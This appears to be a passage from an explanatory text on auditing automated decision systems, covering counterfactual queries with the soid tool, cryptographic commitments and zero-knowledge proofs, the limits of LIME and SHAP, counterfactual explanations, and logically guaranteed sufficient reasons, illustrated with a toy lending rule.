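Removing the default would not have been enough to get A the loan, though A might easily have blamed it because it took three points off the score.

Before asking a "would" question, the investigator should check that the scenario is possible. If no case fits the scenario, the formula is automatically true, and the solver will confirm both that the program would have approved the loan and that it would have refused it.

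In soid, the investigator picks a moment in the log and can change the facts at that moment without explaining how the new facts could have come about. Everything outside the program then stays fixed while it makes its decision, because soid has no model of traffic or other drivers. The answers can therefore show what a car would have decided to do, but not whether a crash would have followed. soid also currently assumes that the program is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always lead to the same output.

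### Three cars that made the same move

Judson and colleagues tested soid on the collision in which a self-driving car without the right of way enters a junction because it registered another car's right-turn signal. They wanted to know the purpose behind the move because the law usually punishes deliberate harm more severely than accidental harm.

Courts can't replay a person's thoughts, so they decide whether someone acted on purpose by asking whether the facts fit purposeful behaviour. The researchers propose doing the same with software, without claiming that a car has intentions in the human sense. They leave it to the law to decide what this implies for the company responsible.

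They consider three possible cars. A reasonable car went ahead because the other car seemed to be turning off. An impatient car didn't care about the risk. A pathological car looks for opportunities to cause crashes. Two questions are enough to tell them apart:

| Question | Reasonable | Impatient | Pathological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could a different turn signal have led the car to stay still? | Yes | No | No |
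| If it had arrived first, and the other car was not signalling a turn, would it have waited? | No | No | Yes |

A "yes" to the question about waiting would not prove much by itself, because a car that waits when it could go first may just be overly cautious. But an overly cautious car would also have stayed still if the turn signal had been different and it lacked the right of way. It is much harder to excuse a car that pushes in regardless of the signal but holds back when it could pass safely.

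To test this, the researchers trained three versions of a car in a simulator, using the same C code but different rewards. The impatient car earned 2,000 points for finishing its journey and lost nothing for a collision. The pathological car earned 500 points for a collision and only 50 for finishing. The reasonable car received a heavy penalty for crashing but could move without the right of way when it was safe. soid had access only to the code and the logs.

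The table shows whether each car could have stayed still once the investigator relaxed certain facts. The times cover symbolic execution and solving, averaged over ten runs on a workstation. The ranges span all three cars and include runs in which the investigator asked the same question in reverse: "would the car always have moved?"

| Facts relaxed | Reasonable | Impatient | Pathological | Program paths | Time |
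|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other car's signal | Yes | No | No | 3 | about 8 seconds |
| The other car's signal, with a third car nearby | Yes | No | No | 3 | about 17 seconds |
| The other car's signal and position | Yes | No | Yes | 19 | 139 to 280 seconds |

Confirming that each car had in fact decided to move took about 4 seconds.

These results differ slightly from the planned pattern of answers. The test that varied the other car's position also let its signal vary, so any signal that stopped the reasonable car in the simpler test could stop it here too. The answers for the reasonable car are therefore yes to both questions, instead of the planned yes and no. The pair of answers is still different for each of the three cars.

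Allowing the position to take any value in a range made the analysis 20 to 30 times slower. Judson and colleagues acknowledge that this slowdown could limit the tool in practice, because learned models depend heavily on such continuous quantities. They also conclude that asking whether a car might have stayed still takes about as long as asking whether it would always have moved. This holds for the simpler tests, but when the position varied, analyzing the pathological car took 280 seconds for one form of the question and 166 for the other.

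A more basic limitation is that the researchers built the three cars themselves and knew which questions would distinguish them. An investigator of a real crash would have to think of the questions, and might never ask the one that exposes a malicious design. soid proves its answers, but it cannot show whether the investigator has asked enough questions.

They also describe, but did not run, an example in which the same approach divides the blame between machines. A pedestrian crosses against the signal, hidden from a self-driving car by a truck. An automated system that manages the junction misclassifies the pedestrian as a cyclist and sends the car a misleading warning. The car later identifies the pedestrian correctly but can't stop in time. If the warning made the car brake, and a correct warning would have made it brake harder, then much of the fault lies with the junction system. If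 the car would have ignored both warnings, the car is at fault.

*soid* (2024), by Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, describes the tool's web interface for lawyers and regulators. The investigator moves a slider to the critical moment, uses menus to change the facts, and asks what the car might or would have done. The paper repeats the earlier case studies and running times and leaves neural networks to future work. Real self-driving cars depend on neural networks, and proofs about these networks require specialised methods.

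### A correct model inside faulty code

The other case study concerns a decision tree that classifies people's risk of diabetes. The tree uses body mass index (BMI), a person's weight in kilograms divided by the square of their height in metres. The program around the tree computes the BMI from weights in pounds and heights in inches without converting them. Someone who weighs 250 pounds and is 70 inches tall has a BMI of about 36, but the program divides 250 by 70² and gets 0.05. In the case the researchers examined, an error of this kind led the system to classify a high-risk person as low-risk.

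An auditor who tested only the tree would find nothing wrong, because it gives the right answer for the BMI it receives. soid analyses the whole program, including the faulty calculation. It confirmed the low-risk result in 0.8 seconds. The researchers then let the weight vary and asked whether any value would have produced a high-risk result. soid took 4 seconds to find that one would.

Judson and colleagues say that these answers show that the weight affected the result and that the missing conversion contributed to the error. The solver alone shows only that the weight affected the result. Somebody still has to notice the missing conversion, although the solver's example could make this easy. If the tree needed a BMI of 30 for a high-risk result, for instance, a person 70 inches tall would have to weigh 147,000 pounds.

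### Whether a program can lie

Judson and colleagues argue that questioning a program with formal methods has one advantage over questioning a person: "while the human can lie, the car cannot." This is true of the program that the investigator analyses, because the solver's answers follow from the code regardless of what the manufacturer wants.

But the manufacturer supplies the code and the logs, and its employees could hand over a well-behaved version of the program or edit the log so that the other car's signal appears to be on. soid would then give rigorous answers based on the wrong program or a false log. The researchers say they assume the program and logs are the real ones, and they suggest secure logging to support this assumption.

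*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) cites the Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015, which showed that a company can program software to act differently during an official test. Symbolic execution of the genuine code could in principle have exposed the branch that recognised the test, so an auditor needs some assurance that the code is genuine.

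### Cryptographic commitments

A cryptographic commitment is the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. It relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string, or to work back from the string to an unknown file. A lender could commit to its rule in three steps:

1. It picks a long random number r and computes c = H(r, m), where H is the hash function and m is the file containing the rule.
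2. It publishes c and keeps r and m private.
3. If a court later demands the rule, the lender hands over r and m. Anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with c.

The lender can't substitute another rule, because the hash would no longer match. In the meantime, c reveals nothing useful about the rule. The random number r is essential for secrecy when there are few possible files. The lending rule allows only 32 possible applicants, so without r a neighbour could hash all 32 files and see which result matched the commitment to A's file.

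If the lender publishes the commitment before it accepts applications, it also shows that it did not design the rule to keep out a particular applicant. But the date has to be reliable, and records can disappear. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes a blockchain-based record-keeping system that prevents back-dating and makes deletions accountable. The public could check that the records complied with certain rules even if both were secret.

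Even with a commitment, the lender could cheat by sealing a meaningless file or refusing to reveal what it sealed. A court could treat either as evidence of bad faith, but it would not learn what the lender had done. The lender could also seal one rule and use another.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof addresses these gaps. It is a way to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The lender publishes separate commitments to the rule, the applicant's file and the decision. It then proves that the sealed rule, applied to the sealed file, gives the sealed decision. The applicant can compare this decision with the letter she received. If the lender uses the same commitment to the rule for every applicant, anyone can see that it applied the same rule to all of them.

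The lending rule is small enough to show how such a proof works. For simplicity, suppose that the rule and the lender's refusal of A are public and only A's file is secret.

First, the lender writes the computation as equations that use only addition and multiplication. Each feature has to satisfy x(x − 1) = 0, which is true only if x is 0 or 1. The refusal is correct if the score is 3 or less, so 3 minus the score must not be negative. Equations can't express "not negative" directly, so the lender writes the difference in binary:

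3 − score = b₀ + 2b₁ + 4b₂, where each b is 0 or 1

For A, the left side is 3 − (−1) = 4, so b₂ is 1 and the other two are 0. For an applicant who scored 4, the left side would be −1, and no choice of zeros and ones gives that. The lender therefore can't prove that it was right to refuse someone who passed. Further equations check that the hash of A's file matches the published commitment.

Scaramuzza and colleagues summarise this step as C(x, w) = y, where C is the set of equations, known as a circuit, x is the public input and y is the public output. The secret values, w, are called the "witness" and here include A's features, the random number and the three binary digits.

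Next, the lender encodes all the values in the computation as a polynomial and commits to it. If every equation holds, certain polynomials built from it are identical. A verifier checks this by asking for their values at a few random points. Two different polynomials of degree one million can agree at no more than a million points, and the verifier chooses from about 10⁷⁶, so a false proof has almost no chance of passing. Extra randomness in the polynomials prevents the revealed values from disclosing anything about A.

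Finally, the lender can do without a live verifier by computing the "random" points from a hash of its own commitments, a technique called the Fiat–Shamir heuristic. The lender can't choose convenient points, because any change to the commitments changes the points. Anyone can check the resulting file at any time.

Neural networks contain steps that are awkward to write with addition and multiplication, such as replacing every negative number with zero. For these steps, the prover shows that each pair of input and output appears in a table computed beforehand. The equations also use whole numbers, so developers have to scale and round the model's weights. If the company runs the unrounded model for its customers, the proof is about a slightly different model, which could matter in a case close to the threshold.

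Proofs can also cover counterfactuals. The lender could prove that A's decision would have been the same with the other postcode, without revealing A's file. It could not produce such a proof for B. Judson and colleagues note that the formulas for their "did" questions are a natural starting point for these proofs.

Proofs that anyone can check might also help people who can't afford to go to court. Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues (2023, *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*) note that litigation after the event can be too expensive for those most in need.

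### How far the technique has come

Researchers have built proofs for many kinds of model, from decision trees to large language models. Scaramuzza and colleagues describe ZKAudit, a system that can prove facts about a model's training and its data without revealing either. It handles MobileNet v2, an image classifier with a few million weights, and a type of model that recommends products.

Their own framework, ZKMLOps, lets a company prove to an auditor that an approved model produced a given output from approved data. It stores the model and the data, picks a suitable proof method and runs it. They tested it with two proof systems, on models for tabular data and on versions of MobileNet v2 of increasing size. The time the framework added to the proof was stable and became negligible as the models grew, largely because the proof itself takes much longer for a bigger model.

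Full proofs require so much computation that other researchers have accepted weaker guarantees. IMMACULATE proves only a random sample of a model's outputs and binds the others into a chain of hashes, so that the company can't alter them later. According to Scaramuzza and colleagues, this reduces the computation per request by orders of magnitude. Priveri, a system for language models, splits the computation between several parties who must not collude, and mixes in test inputs to catch a provider that has switched models. Scaramuzza and colleagues give its running time as 22.1 seconds on Llama-2-7B, which has about seven billion weights. Priveri detects cheating only with a certain probability, so this figure doesn't show how long a zero-knowledge proof would take.

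Sampling works well for checking whether a provider is generally honest, but it is less helpful to a particular applicant. If the lender proves one decision in a hundred, there is a 99% chance that A's refusal is not among them. Scaramuzza and colleagues conclude that full zero-knowledge proofs are best suited to audits on demand, where somebody asks about a specific output. A complaint about a single decision fits this description. Commitments take little compute, so the lender could publish them for all its decisions and run the more compute-intensive proof only when someone complains.

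### What a valid proof leaves open

Suppose the default in A's file belonged to somebody else. The lender could still give a valid proof that its rule, applied to the file, led to a refusal, even though the decision rested on a false fact. The lender could reduce this risk by giving A the random number that opens the commitment to the file. A could then check which facts the lender had used and object to the default, and the lender could not claim afterwards that it had used a different file.

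The proof also doesn't show that the rule is acceptable. The lender can prove that it applied the same rule to B as to everyone else, including the point for a favoured postcode. If the law forbids lenders to use postcodes, the rule is still illegal, however consistently the lender applied it. An auditor could ask for proof that the rule gives postcode no weight, but someone first has to decide that this is the right requirement.

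False inputs are harder to detect in the case of the self-driving car, because nobody can open a file and recognise the mistake. A commitment made at the moment of the crash could show that the car's software registered a right-turn signal. To learn whether the other car's indicator was on, investigators would need evidence from outside the software, such as a witness or another camera.

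## Explanations by feature scores and by counterfactuals

A lender that refuses someone a loan is more likely to give them a short explanation of the decision than to show them its program, its logs or a cryptographic proof. Software can produce such explanations even for models too complicated for anyone to read. One common approach is feature attribution, which gives each feature a score for its contribution to the output. Another is to look for a change to the applicant's file that would have led to a different answer. Both approaches usually work by running the model on altered inputs, so a company can use them without publishing the model.

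### LIME: a simple model fitted around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". They reasoned that a model that is too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply close to one case. LIME works in four steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the case by changing some of its features.
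2. Run the model on each copy.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
4. Fit a simple linear model to the weighted results and report its coefficients as the scores.

If f is the original model, LIME chooses the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(x′) [f(x′) − g(x′)]² + Ω(g)

The sum runs over the copies x′, π(x′) is the weight for closeness, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, such as the number of features g uses.

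The choice of weights can greatly change the explanation. In this example, an approval under the lending rule counts as 1, a refusal counts as 0, and the penalty is left out. If LIME uses only copies that differ from the original in at most one feature, all of applicant A's scores are 0, because the rule refuses every such copy. For applicant B, employment, savings and postcode each score 1, while income and default score 0. If LIME instead gives all 32 possible files equal weight, A and B get identical scores, and postcode scores only 1/16.

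Real models have too many possible inputs to test them all, so LIME uses a random sample of altered copies of the file. Two runs on the same file can produce different scores, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook this kind of uncertainty.

### SHAP: dividing one output among the features

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP ("Shapley additive explanations"). SHAP divides a model's output among the features using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing the proceeds of joint work among the people who did it. Lundberg and Lee showed that, within a broad class of methods, only one way of assigning scores has a set of properties they considered desirable. One of these properties is that the scores add up to the difference between the output for the case being explained and the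 model's average output.

Let v(S) be the average output when the features in a set S keep the applicant's values and the others vary. If N is the full set of d features, the score of feature j is

φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out j.

The formula is easier to understand as a card game in which someone who knows the lending rule, but nothing about A, turns over A's five features one at a time in random order. After each card, she works out A's chance of approval. The score for postcode is the average change in that chance when she turns over the postcode card. The fraction in the formula is the probability that the features in S, and no others, come before postcode.

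Suppose the features are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The rule approves 11 of the 32 possible files, so A's chance starts at 11/32. Postcode only matters to people with B's profile, which is sufficient income and nothing else. Once the player has seen A's income, employment or default, she knows that A isn't one of them, and the postcode card changes nothing. That leaves two cases in which it does:

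- Postcode comes first, with probability 1/5. The chance falls from 11/32 to 10/32.
- Savings comes first and postcode second, with probability 1/20. The chance falls from 3/16 to 2/16.

A's score for postcode is therefore −(1/5 × 1/32) − (1/20 × 1/16) = −3/320.

For B, none of the other cards rules out the profile for which postcode matters. Postcode is equally likely to come first, second, third, fourth or fifth, and the chance then falls by 1/32, 1/16, 1/8, 1/4 or 1/2. The average is −31/160. The same method gives the rest of the scores:

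| Feature | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|
| Income | −0.140 | +0.171 |
| Employment | +0.069 | −0.246 |
| Savings | −0.124 | −0.246 |
| Postcode | −0.009 | −0.194 |
| Default | −0.140 | +0.171 |
| Total | −0.344 | −0.344 |

Both totals equal −11/32, the difference between a refusal (0) and the average output.

A's score for postcode is not zero, although changing only A's postcode could not reverse the refusal. The calculation is correct because the score measures how much a feature's value shifts the expected outcome, averaged over every state of knowledge about the other features. Whether that feature decided the outcome is a separate question, as in Barach's hiring study. A's income and B's postcode have fairly similar scores, but changing B's postcode would reverse B's refusal, while raising A's income would not reverse A's.

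The lender could also apply SHAP to the points total instead of the decision. Postcode would then score −0.5 for both applicants, because half of all applicants have a favoured postcode, which adds one point. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) say in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* that SHAP does exactly what people want for additive models, in which each feature makes its own separate contribution. The points total is additive, but the decision is not, because the effect of one point depends on how close the applicant already is to the pass mark.

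### The choice of background

To calculate v(S), somebody has to decide how the other features vary. There are two common options:

- observational: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest) | X_S = x_S], an average over people who share the applicant's values for the features in S
- interventional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)], which combines the applicant's values with other people's values for the remaining features

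The two versions agree if the features are independent, as they are here. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) notes that most people use the interventional version because it is much easier to estimate. This version can produce impossible cases, such as a 20-year-old with thirty years of employment, and its scores then depend partly on the model's output for those cases.

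The choice of comparison group matters as well. All three scores in this table are correct for the same rule and the same refusal:

| Background | Postcode's score for B |
|---|---|
| All 32 files, equally likely | −0.194 |
| Only people without the favoured postcode | 0 |
| One person, identical to B but with the favoured postcode | −1 |

If everyone in the background lacks the favoured postcode, learning that B lacks it too adds no information. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) concludes from a similar example that two attribution methods can disagree without either being wrong, because the question being answered depends on the background.

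Changing the background can even reverse the sign of a score. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) considers a model whose output is x₁ − x₂², and a person with x₂ = 4. If x₂ is spread evenly between 2 and 5 in the population, x₂² averages 13 and the Shapley value of x₂ is 13 − 16 = −3. If x₂ is spread evenly between 2 and 8, the average is 28 and the Shapley value is +12. Someone who took +12 as advice to increase x₂ would get a lower output.

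### The dispute over Shapley values

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) argues that even exact Shapley values can mislead. It counts a feature as relevant to a decision if the feature belongs to at least one minimal set of features whose values for that person guarantee the outcome. It reports models in which irrelevant features have non-zero scores, relevant features score zero, or an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one. A's postcode is an example of an irrelevant feature with a non-zero score.

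The lending rule is a mild case, since the relevant features have the largest scores for both A and B. But *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that the ranking can be wrong for yes-or-no functions with any number of variables, and warns that people who rely on the ranking may look for a decision's causes in the wrong place. The paper leaves open how common such functions are, which is what an auditor would most like to know.

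One reply is that Shapley scores and relevance are simply different measures. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) reports this objection and rejects it because advocates of the scores have claimed more than that. It quotes a 2010 paper in which Štrumbelj and Kononenko said that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0.

Both sides have a point. A feature is guaranteed a score of zero only if it never changes v, whichever other features are already fixed. A's postcode does change v when little else is known, so its score of −3/320 has a definite meaning. But a reader who relied on the 2010 description would conclude from that score that postcode influenced A's refusal. A score of zero isn't safe to rely on either, because positive and negative contributions can cancel, as *Null importance* (2026) points out.

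Some of the critics want to keep Shapley values. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, propose a new definition of the scores, and *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) also keeps the Shapley formula but changes v, drawing on an index of voting power. For example, v(S) could be 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the outcome and 0 otherwise. Postcode would then score 0 for A and 1/3 for B, which matches its role in the two refusals much better. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) extends the criticism to models with continuous inputs and outputs, answering the complaint that the earlier examples were all discrete.

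*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau and colleagues, 2022) shows that, for a rich enough class of models, any feature score is compatible with any model behavior near a case. The result covers methods, including SHAP, whose scores add up to the output's difference from a baseline and combine linearly across models. An auditor with only the score for income could do no better than guess whether a slightly higher income would help or hurt the applicant. It would help her to know that the model was simple, but *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) finds that scores for single features can fail even for simple functions if some features are correlated, and suggests scoring groups of features instead.

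### The nearest case with a different outcome

A counterfactual explanation is a statement of a change to the input that would have produced a different output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving these to people affected by automated decisions, to help them understand a decision, contest it or get a different one in future. Finding one is a search problem:

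minimise distance(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

A true solution also shows that every input closer to x gets the original output. Günther and colleagues (2025) note that practical software usually returns a nearby input with a different output, which does not guarantee this.

If distance is the number of features changed, B has three nearest counterfactuals. Savings, longer employment or a favoured postcode would reverse the refusal on its own. A would have to change any two of income, savings and default.

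The result depends on how the lender measures distance. If the lender counts points instead of features, a change of postcode is B's only nearest counterfactual, because it adds one point while a change in employment or savings adds two.

### From a counterfactual to recourse

Recourse is a change a person can make to get a better outcome. Many counterfactuals don't offer recourse. A can't undo a default, but could wait until it no longer counts as recent. B could in principle move to a favoured postcode, but few people would do that for a loan.

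The remaining option for A is to get both sufficient income and sufficient savings, which would bring the score to exactly 4. But if A saves the money and moves to a better-paid job, A loses the two points for long employment, so the score is 2 and the lender refuses again. The counterfactual was true, but it assumed that A's length of employment would stay the same while income changed.

Time causes similar problems. In an example from the 2026 paper by Günther and colleagues, a bank tells a 32-year-old applicant that she needs $14,000 in her account instead of $4,000, and she plans to save the difference over two years. Her plan assumes that the advice will still hold when she is 34 and that having more than $14,000 won't hurt her. With a complicated model, either assumption could be false. For a decision tree trained on German credit data, the researchers found that advice to save 100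 Deutschmarks was reliable only if the applicant did not open a checking account, a condition few applicants would have guessed.

The lender may also replace its model in the meantime. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) generated counterfactuals for a typical applicant from one model trained on German credit data and tried them on a second model. Fewer than half worked, although both models had made the same decision about the applicant.

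### What a lender can leave out

B's lender can truthfully write: "You would have received the loan if you had been employed for longer." It never has to mention postcode.

This letter doesn't help B find out whether postcode counted. Longer employment would bring B's score to 5 even if the rule gave no points for postcode, so a lender that prefers to talk about employment would send the same letter under either rule. An auditor can find out whether postcode counted by rerunning B's file with the favoured postcode.

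This is why an explanation chosen by the audited party is weak evidence, even when it is true. It would be stronger if the lender could not choose which explanation to give, for instance because a regulator had fixed the method in advance. An admission against the lender's own interest is also more convincing. If the lender writes that a different postcode would have got B the loan, B has good reason to believe it.

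Bordt and colleagues make this argument about what they call adversarial contexts, in which the people giving and receiving an explanation have opposing interests. They say explanations can be useful in cooperative contexts, such as when a developer looks for faults in her own model. In an adversarial context, the provider can choose the explanation method, its settings, the comparison data and, to some extent, the model itself.

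Their experiments suggest that this leaves a provider a lot of freedom. The German credit data describes each applicant by 20 features, and with a common type of model they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. For one person in a set of income data, SHAP gave the first of 12 features a large score, while another method, DiCE, ranked it ninth in importance. On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on about 94% of cases, but their SHAP scores could still differ considerably for a patient they agreed on. Most of these are illustrations from individual cases, so they show that ordinary, defensible choices can be enough to produce an explanation that suits a provider, but not how often a provider could find one.

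A dishonest provider can also disguise a discriminatory model. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built models that discriminated by race or sex but received innocent-looking explanations. They used data on 6,172 criminal defendants, 1,994 US communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. In the simplest version of the test, LIME ranked a harmless feature first for 91% to 100% of the cases held back for testing, depending on the dataset, and SHAP did so for 84% to 100%. The models altered to fool SHAP made the same decisions as the original discriminatory models in only 75% to 91% of cases. Even so, an auditor cannot treat innocent-looking scores as proof that a model ignores race.

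### How many cases it takes to check an explanation

Applicants could try to protect themselves by pooling the decisions and explanations they receive and looking for contradictions. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) works out how many cases the applicants would need.

They treat a local explanation as a region around a case and a simple rule that is supposed to match the model there. For B, the rule might be "we refuse everyone without long employment, savings or a favoured postcode". The explanation's error is the share of people in the region for whom the rule and the model disagree. The auditor has to estimate how many of the provider's explanations have an error above some limit. She receives a random sample of cases, with the decision and explanation for each, and cannot choose the cases.

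To check an explanation this way, she needs other people who fall in its region. B's example covers 4 of the 32 possible profiles. If all profiles are equally common, about 12 in 100 applicants can help test it. If there were twenty yes-or-no features and the explanation covered a single profile, only about one applicant in a million could help.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that this is a basic limit. The number of cases an auditor needs grows roughly as 1/λ, where λ is the share of the population in the smallest region that any of the explanations covers. With substantially fewer cases, the auditor's estimate will be wrong at least a third of the time for some combination of model and explanations. They also give an auditing method that succeeds with a number of cases proportional to 1/λ, apart from terms that depend on the accuracy required.

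The regions can be extremely small. In one example, the data lies on three nested spheres, and the model gives the middle sphere a different label from the other two. Any linear explanation for a point on the outer sphere is either wrong about at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of dimensions. For d = 20, that limit is less than one case in a billion.

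These are worst-case results, and they don't cover SHAP, whose scores don't come with a region. They also assume that the auditor has to wait for suitable cases to turn up. If she can submit her own files, she can create as many as she likes inside the region. By the 3/n rule, if about 60 random files from the region produce no disagreement, she can be 95% confident that the explanation is wrong about less than 5% of the region. She needs the same number however rare the region is, but the files have to be realistic. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditors need more access to the model.

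### What an auditor can do instead

Bordt and colleagues draw a more radical conclusion: "once we have querying access, the explanations are useless." An examiner who can run the model should ignore the lender's explanations and test directly for whatever worries her. Direct testing works well when she already has a suspicion, such as one about B's postcode. When she doesn't, an explanation may still help her decide where to look, and she can compute one herself, choosing the method and background.

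She could also demand several explanations for each case. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes the most complete version, which combines all the nearest counterfactuals into one statement. For B it would be "long employment or savings or a favoured postcode", so the lender could no longer leave out the postcode. But finding every nearest counterfactual takes a lot of computation, and for some models there are infinitely many.

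They therefore recommend a shorter form, which guarantees the new outcome for a whole group of inputs. B's lender could say that with long employment B would get the loan whatever B's savings and postcode, as long as income and default record stayed the same. In experiments on tree-based models and neural networks, these explanations generally required no more changes than those from popular counterfactual methods. The shorter form is better advice for B because it still holds if B spends some savings. But it may be worse evidence about the rule than the original letter, because "whatever your postcode" is true but suggests that postcode plays no part.

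Faithfulness tests check whether an explanation matches the model. An auditor can change a feature with a high score and see whether the output changes, or compare LIME's simple model with the original on new, altered copies of the case. Such tests catch invented explanations, but the letter about employment would pass them. As an extreme example, Günther and colleagues (2025) point out that an "explanation" that only repeats the model's output is perfectly faithful but tells the applicant nothing.

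They propose a stricter requirement. An explanation is informative if the set of models that would have produced both the output and the explanation is less complex than the set of all models that could have produced the output. Complexity here means how well the models in a set can fit random labels. SHAP fails this test if the applicant knows only that the model is a decision tree of unlimited size, and counterfactuals fail if she knows only that it is a smooth function. Both can pass if she also knows that the tree is shallow or that the function cannot change quickly.

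The provider can also make an explanation informative by stating where it holds. The 2026 paper proposes "explanation cards" that do this. A card for a loan applicant states the suggested change, the range in which it stays valid and the other changes that could undo it. A card for SHAP includes a warning when the scores are misleading. In one example, a chart of SHAP scores for patients with similar features rises with age, but the patient's own predicted risk of heart disease falls as the model's age input increases. To detect this, the software varies the age of each patient in the group and plots the smallest and largest changes in the prediction. A wide gap between them means that a doctor should not use the SHAP chart to judge the effect of age.

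The provider still writes the card, so an auditor has to check its claims. Checking them is easier than judging a bare score, because the card specifies a region and the auditor can run the model on files inside it.

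## Sufficient reasons and other explanations with a logical guarantee

An auditor who runs a model on sample files can catch a false explanation but can't prove a true one. If she has the model itself, she can use a solver to prove it. Some researchers therefore define an explanation as a statement that a solver can prove. Under their best-known definition, the lender could not have left postcode out of its letter to applicant B.

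A sufficient reason is a minimal set of the case's feature values that guarantees the output whatever the other features are. The only sufficient reason for B's refusal is that B lacks long employment, savings and a favoured postcode (E = 0, S = 0, Z = 0). The lender can't drop postcode from this reason, because someone with sufficient income and a favoured postcode gets the loan even without long employment or savings.

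### Definitions and names

Write f for the model and x for the case. A set of features X is sufficient if

f(x′) = f(x) for every input x′ that has the same values as x on X

It is a sufficient reason if no smaller set inside it is also sufficient.

A contrastive set is a minimal set of features that can change the output if they alone may vary. A set Y can change the output if

f(x′) ≠ f(x) for some input x′ that has the same values as x outside Y

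and it is contrastive if no smaller set inside it can do so. B has three contrastive sets, {E}, {S} and {Z}.

Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, introduced sufficient reasons as "prime-implicant explanations", after the logicians' term for a minimal set of conditions that makes a formula true. They studied models that answer yes or no by calculating a probability and comparing it with a threshold. They converted each model into a decision diagram, a kind of flowchart that gives the same answer as the model for every input, and searched the diagram for explanations. In one example, a university's model gives a first-time applicant with work experience, good grades and a passed entrance exam a 0.997 probability of admission. Work experience and good grades are enough by themselves, because any applicant with both has a probability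 of at least 0.906, above the threshold of 0.5.

In 2019, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva defined the same kind of explanation for machine-learning models in general and called it an "abductive explanation". Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, adopted the name "sufficient reason". Contrastive sets are usually called "contrastive explanations", but Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, call them "necessary reasons". That name can be misleading because Darwiche and Hirth had already used it for a decision's only sufficient reason, such as B's.

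### The deletion algorithm

An auditor can find a sufficient reason as follows:

1. Fix all the values in the file.
2. Free one feature and ask a solver whether the output can now change.
3. If it can, fix the feature again. If it can't, leave the feature free.
4. Repeat until every feature has had its turn.

*Beyond Explaining Predictions* (Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) specifies the query in step 2. The solver receives the values that are still fixed, the model written as constraints, and the opposite of the actual output. If it returns "unsatisfiable", the feature can stay free.

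For applicant A, who has only long employment and a recent default, the solver must check whether any file with the remaining fixed values can score 4 or more.

| Feature freed | Values still fixed | Highest possible score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | E = 1, S = 0, Z = 0, D = 1 | 2 | Leave free |
| E | S = 0, Z = 0, D = 1 | 2 | Leave free |
| S | Z = 0, D = 1 | 4 | Fix again |
| Z | S = 0, D = 1 | 3 | Leave free |
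| D | S = 0 | 6 | Fix again |

The result is {S = 0, D = 1}, so the rule refuses everyone who has no savings and a recent default. One pass is enough, because a feature that the auditor had to fix again would still be necessary later, when fewer values are fixed.

The result depends on the order, however. If she frees savings first, she gets {I = 0, D = 1}, and if she frees the default first, she gets {I = 0, S = 0}. A's refusal has only these three sufficient reasons. For B, every order leads to {E = 0, S = 0, Z = 0}.

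### How reasons and contrastive sets determine each other

To get the loan, A would have to change two of income, savings and default, so the contrastive sets are {I, D}, {I, S} and {S, D}. These happen to be the same pairs of features as in A's sufficient reasons.

For both applicants, each sufficient reason is a minimal hitting set of the contrastive sets, meaning that it contains at least one feature from every contrastive set and no smaller subset of it does. A's reason {I = 0, S = 0} shares a feature with each of the three pairs, but income alone would miss {S, D} and savings alone would miss {I, D}. For B, a set that hits {E}, {S} and {Z} must contain all three features.

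This is true of any model. If a set of fixed features misses a contrastive set, the features in that contrastive set can vary and change the output, so the fixed features aren't sufficient. Conversely, if the fixed features aren't sufficient, varying the free ones can change the output, so the free features include a contrastive set that the fixed features miss. Each contrastive set is also a minimal hitting set of the sufficient reasons. Ignatiev and colleagues note that this duality has led to efficient programs for listing both.

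An auditor can also use it to check a lender's claims. Suppose the lender tells B that the only single changes that would have helped were longer employment and savings. If those were B's only contrastive sets, {E = 0, S = 0} would be a sufficient reason. A solver can refute that by finding an approved applicant with E = 0, S = 0, a high enough income and a favoured postcode.

### Testing for a protected feature

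Darwiche and Hirth call a decision "biased" if changing only protected features would have changed it. This narrow definition does not depend on whether the lender had a good justification. Their test is that a decision depends on a protected feature if and only if every sufficient reason for the decision contains that feature.

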